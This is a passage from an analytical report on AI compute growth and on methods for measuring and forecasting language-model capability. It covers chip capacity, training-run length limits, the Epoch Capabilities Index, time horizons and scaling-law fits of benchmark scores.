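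Utilisation may have improved by about 1.1× a year, but figures were available for only 22 models, and Epoch AI left it out. The shares are otherwise fairly stable. Counting only the five largest models raises chips' share to 48%, and starting in 2017 or 2019 changes little. A chip's speed depends on the number format it uses, so part of the 27% comes from the move to less precise arithmetic.

### Chip sales, spending and single runs

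News about AI compute usually covers data centres, chip sales and company budgets rather than training compute, F. These figures reflect computing capacity, which developers also use for experiments and for answering users' requests. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users and the other half to research and development, which includes training.

Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. The result is a theoretical maximum speed, and the sales figures include delivered chips that are not yet running. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, but perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running.

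| Quantity | What it measures | Recent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the five largest language models | Operations in one final training run | 5× since 2020 |
| New chip capacity worldwide | Peak speed of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5× since 2024 |
| OpenAI's capacity | Peak speed of all the chips it uses | About 4× in 2024 and in 2025 |
| Largest single data centre | Peak speed at one site | 3.3× since August 2024 |
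| Anthropic's compute spending | Dollars, for all uses | 4× |
| OpenAI's compute spending | Dollars, for all uses | 3× |

Growth in new chip capacity has slowed from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The data-centre figure is a yearly rate calculated from the seven-month doubling time in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

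Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. If Redwood Research's multiplication is updated with these newer spending growth rates and the current 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, it gives growth of 4.5 to 6 times a year instead of 3.5. But the budgets now pay for far more than training, and hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, so the money bought less capacity than the multiplication implies.

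Capacity can also grow for years without a larger training run. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's site in Atlanta could carry out 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Based on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that is 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month, nearly as much as all of Grok 4's training. OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose that year from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Chip sales are therefore a poor substitute for F and are better used to set a ceiling on how fast F can grow over several years.

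### Limits on longer runs and larger clusters

A third of past growth came from longer runs, and that source has an economic limit. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date and must decide how long before it to start training. A run of T years performs a number of operations proportional to T, but it uses the chips and methods available at the start. If chips and methods together improve at a rate r, in natural logarithms per year, starting T years early reduces the value of each operation by a factor of e^(−rT). The developer wants the largest value of

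T × e^(−rT)

and this occurs at T = 1/r. Suppose methods improve threefold a year and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. Then r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best run lasts 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches the central estimate from Epoch AI, whose 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If methods improve 4.5-fold a year, as Redwood Research guesses, the best length falls to 6.7 months. Fast progress in methods is thus a reason for shorter runs.

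The length of training runs for frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. On that trend, runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped lengthening while the number and speed of chips grew as before, the rates in the decomposition above imply that compute would grow by roughly 2.4 to 2.7 times a year. Epoch AI's draft analysis *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives 3.2 times a year for the five largest language models, with an interval of 2.3 to 4.3. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, including chips at several sites for a single run.

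Larger orders of chips take longer to fill. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Building a new data centre takes one to two years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a model and deploying it. Investors who want to see returns before paying for the next expansion have to wait longer each time, so growth slows. xAI, however, finished its first Colossus data centre in only 122 days.

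This argument concerns a developer's whole stock of chips. A single training run can keep growing for a while if the developer diverts chips from experiments or from serving users. The slowdown also had not reached OpenAI's budget by 2026. OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the argument, but the company has since planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

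Chip output sets a firmer limit for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the bottlenecks in 2025 as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, rather than the processors themselves. Money looks less likely to limit compute soon, at least for Anthropic, whose expansion was the subject of Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

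OpenAI and Anthropic have so far increased their compute faster than the world's supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. Together they used about 15% to 20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers a case where the two companies start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as total production. Continued fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

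## Putting benchmark results from different years on one scale

Training compute is measured in operations, a unit that doesn't change from year to year, but capability has no natural unit. Scoring 60% on a school maths test is very different from scoring 60% on a set of research problems, and few models have been tested on both. To find the capability C in the equation C = k ln F + b, an analyst has to put such results on one scale without assuming in advance how fast capability grew.

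### Why raw scores make a poor time series

In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and GPT-4o mini, released 16 months later, scores 91%. On the OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition maths problems, they score 1% and 7%. GSM8K was too easy to separate the two models, and the competition problems were nearly too hard. Hard tests also don't stay hard for long. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced maths problems. A few months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a revised version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

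Random guessing sets a floor on multiple-choice scores. With four options, it earns 25%, so a raw score of 40% is only (40 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 20% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and a raw score of 70% is 60% of the way. Going from 40% to 70% therefore triples the score corrected for guessing, even though the raw score less than doubles. Errors in the answer key also create a ceiling, because a model loses the point when it answers those questions correctly.

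Results also depend on how the evaluator ran the test. When Anthropic's safeguards flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5, the model gave no answer, and evaluators could either count a failure or send the prompt to the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded such a switch on about 8% of its tasks, so the choice could move a simple average by up to 8 points. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine on which a fallback model was used. Counting those nine as failures would have lowered Fable's average by another 7%. Rankings can also change with the effort setting.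 Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* notes that Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's main index at maximum effort but ties with its rivals one setting lower.

Averaging many benchmarks doesn't solve the problem, because the average's maintainers have to keep replacing saturated tests. Artificial Analysis revised its index twice within about a week in September 2026, dropping GPQA Diamond and adding harder tests. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 61 to 55 to 53, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 66 to 57 to 53. Neither model had changed, but a chart that joined the three versions would show Fable 5.1 losing 13 points in about a week.

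Test questions can also leak into training text, which researchers call contamination. Developers often search for exact matches, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists several things this search misses: paraphrased questions, training sets derived from a benchmark, and repeated checks against the same hidden test. Anyone who has the training data can search more carefully. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Outsiders can't do this for most frontier models because the developers keep their training data private.

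### Training towards the test

A developer can raise a score without any leak by training on the same kind of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this matters. They took 56 open models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, estimated each one's pre-training compute with the 6ND rule, and split the models at November 2023, when developers began to describe such practices in their reports. They then fitted

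score = guessing level + slope × (log compute above a threshold) + θ

where θ applies only to the newer models. It is their average lead at equal compute.

To remove differences in how much the models had already trained on the test tasks, the team gave every model the same extra training before the test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. To check the method, they deliberately recreated the problem by training some of the older models on these tasks. They compared these models with copies that hadn't had that training, then gave both groups further training.

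| Gap at equal pre-training compute, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer over older, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after further practice for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

After the extra training, scores still rose with compute and followed the fitted line more closely than before, so the training did not simply make all models alike. Memorised answers are also unlikely to explain the newer models' lead on MMLU. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no lead in the standard format, in which the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. When the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU, because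 they were better at that format.

An analyst who used these raw scores would attribute the whole lead to b, the quality of the recipe. Yet an older model could match it with very little extra compute. The maths problems total 200 million tokens, and training a model with 7 billion parameters on them three times takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.03% of what Meta used to pre-train Llama 2 7B. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider such practice legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and getting better at exam questions is a real improvement. But it is weak evidence of improvement at work that doesn't resemble an exam. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the size of the effect may be different today.

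Ho and colleagues looked for a similar distortion in their capability scores. Using only tests from 2024 or later, they compared benchmarks on which at least one large developer had published a result with benchmarks on which none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the published set, equal to about two and a half months of frontier progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave gaps as large, so this could be chance. With only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. It also would not detect the effect of practice that helps on every test of a given format, because that would raise both sets equally.

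### The Rosetta Stone model

Ho and colleagues don't compare percentages directly. They estimate the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model at once, much as examiners compare candidates who sat different papers. Their equation is

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. In log-odds the curve becomes a straight line:

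ln(p/(1 − p)) = α(C − D)

The team fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A full table would have 6,802 entries, so about four-fifths are missing, and models with no benchmark in common have to be compared through other models. For example, Llama 2 7B has a score on GSM8K, GPT-4o mini has scores on GSM8K and the OTIS problems, and OpenAI's o3 has scores on the OTIS problems and FrontierMath. These overlaps form a chain from Llama 2 to o3. One chain like this is weak, because GPT-4o mini's scores, 91% on GSM8K and 7% on the OTIS problems, lie near the flat ends of the two curves. Ho and colleagues therefore kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, which gives many chains.

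Different sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes can fit the scores equally well. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves each C − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving every slope leaves each α(C − D) unchanged. To settle on one set, Ho and colleagues fix the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, at 0 and its slope at 1. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate. The fitting program adjusts them to minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

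The ECI uses the same equation but sets its scale by fixing the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, instead of using a benchmark.

### A prediction worked through

Epoch AI's 2025 data include ECI values and benchmark scores for Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3. To show the arithmetic, we can use these to find each benchmark's slope and difficulty, then predict GPT-5's scores. A proper fit would need more than two models.

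| | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (ECI 134.6) | 31% | 2% |
| o3, high effort (ECI 144.3) | 84% | 10% |
| Slope α | 0.255 | 0.176 |
| Difficulty D | 137.7 | 156.7 |
| Predicted for GPT-5, high effort (ECI 149.6) | 95% | 22% |
| Actual score of GPT-5, high effort | 91% | 27% |

On the OTIS problems, 31% is −0.80 in log-odds and 84% is 1.66. Dividing the difference of 2.46 by the 9.6 ECI points between the two models gives a slope of about 0.255. The difficulty is the ECI at which the score reaches 50% and the log-odds are zero, which is 0.80/0.255 = 3.1 points above Gemini. GPT-5 is 11.9 points above the difficulty, so its predicted log-odds are 0.255 × 11.9 = 3.03, or a score of 95%.

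Both predictions are off by 4 or 5 points, compared with a typical error of about 10 points in Ho and colleagues' full fit. The example isn't an independent test, because Epoch AI estimated GPT-5's capability partly from these same scores.

A small change in a very low score can shift a benchmark's estimated difficulty considerably. In the table, FrontierMath's estimated difficulty would drop from 156.7 to 153.1 if Gemini had scored 1% instead of 2%. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because nearly all models were still on the flat lower part of the curve. The curve also flattens near the top. One extra ECI point raises a score by α × p × (1 − p), which on the OTIS problems is 6.4 percentage points for a model at 50% but only 1.2 for a model at 95%. A measurement error of two percentage points therefore shifts the capability estimate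 by 0.3 ECI points at 50% and by 1.7 at 95%.

### The yearly trend, in both units

Among models that set a new record at release, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The two anchor models allow a conversion. Ho and colleagues put the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so one unit is worth

(150 − 130)/(2.65 − 1.81) = 23.8 ECI points

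and the trend becomes 13.1 points a year, with an interval of 10.7 to 16.0. The same conversion puts Claude 2, GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and o3 within 1.2 points of Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, so it holds up well across the range. It is easy to pick the wrong anchor, though. The October 2024 model that is also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.97, and using it by mistake would give 16.2 points a year.

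Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate of 14 points a year lies well inside the converted interval. That estimate covers reasoning models since September 2024 (the rate for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year), but Ho and colleagues' data start in 2023 and include slower years. When Ho and colleagues added the few models they had from before 2023, their estimate fell to 0.42 units, or 10 points, a year. The choice of benchmarks made less difference. When they randomly dropped some benchmarks, 100 times, they got a median of 0.54 units a year and a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64.

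The highest score so far is 174, which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to record-setting models up to June, had projected 168 for that week, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 174. The record is therefore about five months ahead of the trend line and at the upper end of that interval.

Small score differences between models mean little. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all score between 161 and 162.5, while Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159 to 166. Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index with new data. Fable 5 scored 161 when ProPakistani reported its record and 162.5 in the September data, so an analyst should save the version used. Older and weaker models have wider intervals. GPT-4's runs from 121 to 130, and the interval for LLaMA-7B, Meta's smallest model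 of early 2023, runs from 86 to 103. These wide intervals matter for k, the return to compute, because Ho and colleagues estimated it from Llama models, and only errors that affect the whole family equally would cancel out.

### Time horizons

ECI points have no meaning outside the index, whereas the time horizon is measured in a familiar unit, human working time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, times people on a set of software tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. An agent with a horizon of three hours can do about half of the tasks that take a skilled person three hours, though it may need only minutes to do them.

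Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability score predicts this measure. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that METR had tested and checked it on the rest. The score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). Single benchmarks mostly did worse. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. The fitted formula, in minutes, is

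time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

It gives 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold a year, doubling about every four months.

A doubling of the time horizon takes ln 2/3.69 = 0.19 units, or 4.5 ECI points, close to the 5 points that Epoch AI found when it launched the index. Fable 5.2's lead of 24 points over GPT-5 would then correspond to about five doublings, and to a horizon of roughly 80 to 120 hours. This extrapolates far beyond the models in the fit. To measure such a horizon directly, METR would have to pay people to do tasks that take several weeks. Time-horizon measurements can therefore run out of hard tasks, as benchmarks can. They also cover only software work, so a match with the ECI is limited evidence about other skills.

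### Whether one number is enough

Ho and colleagues assume that a single number describes each model. If so, the gaps between predicted and actual scores should look random, but some depend on who developed the model. Recent Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests real software repairs, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern, apparently because the developers concentrated on different skills.

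In Epoch AI's published scores, models with nearly the same ECI can differ widely on a single benchmark. In the 2025 data, an April version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.1 both have an ECI of 138.6, but Gemini scores 73% on the OTIS problems and Opus scores 40%. Part of this gap comes from the settings. With 27,000 tokens for reasoning before it answers, Opus 4.1 scores 69%, while its ECI rises by only two points. On GSM8K, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder scores 84% and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-180B scores 54%, although their ECI values differ by less than half a point.

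Greg Burnham analysed the structure of these differences in 2025, using almost the same data. He used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores on which models differ most. Two components accounted for most of the variation. One was close to Ho and colleagues' capability score. Burnham called the other "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and maths, a profile common among Claude models.

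Since then Epoch AI has added separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. They use the general scale, so a model with 160 in maths and 155 overall does as well on maths tests as a typical model with a general score of 160. At the current pace, that five-point lead equals about four months of progress. The general index also includes the maths and software benchmarks, so its agreement with those two indices is partly automatic. The cybersecurity index includes tests that the general index leaves out.

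A single score is therefore adequate for tracking a long trend, in which the frontier moves by dozens of points, but risky for comparing two models of similar age. The score also depends on the mix of tests. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two halves would double its weight without changing any question. If developers shift their effort towards coding while most of the tests cover maths and general knowledge, the index will understate their progress. Anyone studying a particular skill should repeat the analysis with an index for that skill, even if it covers fewer models.

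### Linear on which scale?

Epoch AI describes the ECI frontier as rising linearly, but that trend depends on the scale as well as on the models. The same progress can be exponential when measured in hours of time horizon. Suppose the ECI frontier rises by 14 points a year and the time horizon doubles with every 5 points. If the frontier model scores 150 and has a horizon of 3 hours, the frontier models one and two years later will score 164 and 178 and have horizons of about 21 and 145 hours.

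Converting Ho and colleagues' units to ECI points only shifts and stretches the scale, so a straight line stays straight and a trend twice as steep as another stays twice as steep. A nonlinear conversion, such as the one from points to hours, can create or remove an acceleration. The size of the 2024 speed-up also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it at 90% on the ECI and 40% on METR's time horizon.

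The shape of Ho and colleagues' scale depends on their assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-curve. Their data provide little test of this assumption, because a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fit just as well (R² of 0.87 against 0.86). The scale also doesn't always match people's impressions. Many users found the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive than the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the first is 0.6 units on the scale and the second is 1.0. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made progress less noticeable, and they caution that scores for models as old as GPT-3 are unreliable.

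The number of points credited to compute therefore depends on the scale, as does the straight-line relationship between C and ln F, but a comparison of compute at equal capability does not. If an old recipe needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain set of scores and a new one needs 10²⁴, the reduction is tenfold whether we label that capability 130 points, 1.81 units or 8 minutes.

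## Predicting benchmark scores from training compute

A developer planning a training run wants to know what score a given amount of compute will produce. Analysts need the same relationship to estimate how much past progress came from compute and how much from recipes. Scores are harder to predict than loss because they have a floor and a ceiling, change with post-training, and can stay near zero for small models on a hard test even as loss falls steadily.

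### From compute to loss to score

The usual method has two steps. Researchers fit loss to compute within one model family, then fit the score to loss:

L = E + A/F^γ

score = σ(s(L₀ − L))

L is usually the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions, and the score is corrected for guessing. L₀ is the loss at which the score reaches 50%, and s sets how steeply scores rise as loss falls. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) applied the two steps to each of 17 tasks and combined the results into one score. It predicted a score of 38.4% for a model that was trained with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP and left out of every fit. The actual score was 38.7%.

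*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises the second step for assuming that a model's average loss is enough to predict its score on every task, and that the relationship follows an S-curve. The first assumption holds up well when models learn from similar text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, some trained several times on the same text and others on paraphrases. On every task, all the runs fell on a single curve of score against loss. A review, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), reports that the relationship between loss and score holds even when the architecture and tokeniser change, provided the pre-training data stay fixed.

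Loss predicts benchmark scores much less well across developers, who train on different data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on web text and by their scores on six hard benchmarks. The rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It rose to 0.81 when the models were ranked instead by a combination of measures of how well they predicted the steps of worked solutions. Loss on general text is therefore a poor way to compare different companies' training recipes.

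The second step also needs small models that score above chance. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one model in the open Delphi research family, reports a preregistered loss forecast, based on experiments with 300 times less compute, that came within 0.2% of the final loss of the largest Delphi model (10²³ FLOP). But the smaller Delphi models scored too low on benchmarks to show a trend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Delphi forecasters had to fit the step from loss to accuracy on other developers' models, which brings back the problem of different training data.

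### Fitting scores straight to compute

A team at Apple left out the middle step. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they fitted

−ln Q = A/F^α

where Q is the score corrected for guessing, and A and α are different for each benchmark. The team carried out 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, on a mixture of web text, code and maths. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K.

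In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. The team attributes this gap to small mistakes in the predicted loss that grow when the second step converts the loss into a score.

Taking logarithms again puts the formula in a familiar form:

−ln(−ln Q) = α ln F − ln A

This has the form C = k ln F + b, with k = α and b = −ln A. It is an alternative to log-odds, and the choice between them affects long forecasts. Suppose a model family scores 30% at 10²¹ FLOP and 50% at 10²² FLOP. Then −ln Q falls from 1.204 to 0.693, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.576. The formula predicts 67% at 10²³ FLOP and 79% at 10²⁴ FLOP. A straight line in log-odds through the same two points predicts 70% and 84%.

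The tested range of 6.7 times equals about 14 months of growth in frontier compute. The formula works only once a model scores clearly above chance, and the team dropped results less than 5 points above chance. When they trained a second set of models on C4, a collection of web pages, the models stayed at chance on code and maths. The values of A and α for one mixture of data therefore can't be used for another.

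The formula above applies to models with the same ratio of training tokens to parameters. For other ratios, the team replaced the right-hand side with A/N^α + B/D^β, the Chinchilla formula without its constant term. The average error was 1.8 points on runs held out for being the largest or having the most tokens per parameter. All these results cover only pre-training, so reinforcement learning or other tuning could change the scores.

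### Pooling public models

Few outsiders can afford 130 training runs, but hundreds of public models already exist. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected 77 base models (models without post-training) from 21 families. They used principal component analysis to reduce each model's scores on eight benchmarks to three numbers, which together captured about 97% of the variation. Their method has two equations:

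S = θ ln F + ν

log-odds of the score on a new task = β · S + α

S is the set of three capability numbers. The values of θ and ν differ between families, which means some families turn compute into capability more efficiently than others. Because β and α are the same for every model, models with the same capabilities should do equally well on a new task, whoever made them.

Within each family, the main capability number rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. The slope varied widely, from 0.13 per tenfold increase for Meta's early OPT models to 0.58 for its later CodeLlama models, so a single curve of score against compute fits the pooled models badly. Ruan and colleagues measured how much worse its predictions are by fitting both kinds of curve to weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones on four tasks where other researchers had described ability as appearing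 suddenly with scale. The table gives the root mean squared errors of these predictions.

| Task | Error when predicting from compute | Error when predicting from capability |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

The team also published predictions in May 2024, which held up well when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. On AgentBench, a set of tasks for AI agents, they predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 from weaker models with an error of about 1.5 points.

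These errors are small partly because the method requires the new model's scores on other benchmarks, so someone must already have trained and tested the model. To forecast from compute alone, an analyst would have to extend the model family's own trend line, which is often based on three to five models.

Ruan and colleagues express a model's capability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. This is effective compute measured against one fixed recipe, and in this report's notation it equals exp((C − b)/k) with Llama 2's values of k and b. The unit is easy to understand, but an error in Llama 2's slope changes every model's figure. The method also assumes that test questions haven't leaked into training data and that every model in a family is equally efficient.

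### Working with single questions

A benchmark score averages over easy and hard questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, model each question separately:

θ = a ln F + b

score = average over all questions of σ(dⱼ(θ − zⱼ))

Here θ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the difficulty of question j, and dⱼ is how sharply that question separates strong models from weak ones. The formula gives the same S-curve that Ho and colleagues used for whole benchmarks. The team recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct option, instead of marking answers right or wrong. This probability can rise well before the model starts choosing that option.

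The data came from 6,612 checkpoints (saved stages of training runs) and 37,682 multiple-choice questions in ten benchmarks. The models had between 4 million and 1 billion parameters and were trained on 25 data mixtures. Truong and colleagues estimated the questions' properties from five of the mixtures. For each model trained on the other 20, they needed only 50 questions per benchmark.

The test was whether results from small models could predict which of two data mixtures would give the better score at 1 billion parameters. The new method matched a two-step fit that used the same kind of probabilities and all the questions on ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and MMLU, and did better than that fit on four other benchmarks. It produced no usable trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, because nearly all the questions were about equally difficult and each gave little information about a model's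 ability.

Ability estimated on ARC Easy alone also predicted the scaling curve on ARC Challenge well. But the method can't be used on a new benchmark until other models have answered its questions. It's also possible to rank two data mixtures correctly without predicting either score accurately. No model in this pre-training experiment had more than 1 billion parameters, so the experiment offers little evidence about how frontier models' scores rise with training compute.

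### The best scores at each level of compute

Most models in use have had post-training, and models built on the same base can score very differently. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated the score a developer can reach with good post-training, given the compute used to pre-train the base model. They used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and tested about 2,400 more themselves.

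For each benchmark, they drew a curve through the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute:

boundary = y₀ + h × σ(a + β log₁₀ F)

The curve starts at y₀ and levels off at y₀ + h. The fitting program weights each point a model scores above the curve 49 times as heavily as each point a model scores below it, so about 2% of models end up above the curve.

Zhang and colleagues avoided using the highest score because a single suspicious model could determine it. For example, a model named Benchmaxx, built on Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B, scored 83% on the reasoning test BBH, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%. They didn't investigate why Benchmaxx scored so high.

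The table shows their estimates for 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 2 70B.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Gain from post-training | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Large | Rose at first |
| BBH | Varied reasoning | 70.0% | Small | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 56.3% | Small | Stable |
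| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition maths | 53.9% | Large | Kept rising |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 53.5% | Small | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Small | Stable |

To test stability, the team divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first running up to June 2024 and the others covering the next three quarters, through March 2025. They fitted a curve to each period and checked it against models from the next. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of later models at or below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

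That test is fairly easy to pass. A flat line at a score of 100% would miss the target by only two points, because every model would be at or below it. The penalty used for fitting is more informative because it also rises when a curve is too high. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the penalty on later models was 21% lower for the S-curve than for a flat line fitted to the same earlier models, so compute helps to predict the best scores. But the check covered only levels of compute found in both periods, so it doesn't show that the curves hold for larger training runs.

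On MATH Level 5, more of the later models scored above the old boundary than the curve allowed for. In a separate analysis by model size, the attainable MATH Level 5 score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These figures hold size fixed but not compute, and newer models of a given size are often trained on more text, so better training recipes explain only part of the gain. The 53.9% in the table comes from all the periods together and probably understates what a developer could achieve now.

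The 2,400 additional models date from April 2024 to March 2026. Their best scores mostly stayed under the leaderboard's boundary, and maths was again the main exception. This extends the check by a year, but if no models reach the boundary, it may be too high.

Zhang and colleagues also found that base models with more training compute quite often scored lower than those with less. This happened much less often with the boundary for post-trained models. They conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts its score before post-training. Part of the difference is statistical, because the 98th percentile of many models' scores varies less than the score of a single base model.

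### Why the boundary may look too stable

If the best score at a given amount of compute doesn't change, then recipe quality, b, hasn't risen for the best models in the sample. The study seems to suggest that open models improved mainly by using more compute on four of the six benchmarks.

However, many of the later models reused existing base models. Most entries on the leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of a few base models, and Llama 3 8B alone accounts for 633 entries, spread over all four periods. A base model's pre-training is fixed once the developer releases it, so a new fine-tuned version can't show an improvement in pre-training. A stable boundary on knowledge tests may therefore mean only that further tuning adds little knowledge.

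Nine months of later releases is also a short period for detecting slow change. The base models that appear most often have at most about 72 billion parameters, which leaves out the largest models and everything from the leading closed developers.

The team also examined some frontier models, including closed ones, using public data. GPQA Diamond scores rose with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME maths competition showed no relationship with it. This sample had far fewer models, and compute figures for closed models are often guesses. Still, the result suggests that differences in training method can hide the effect of compute on frontier models' maths scores.

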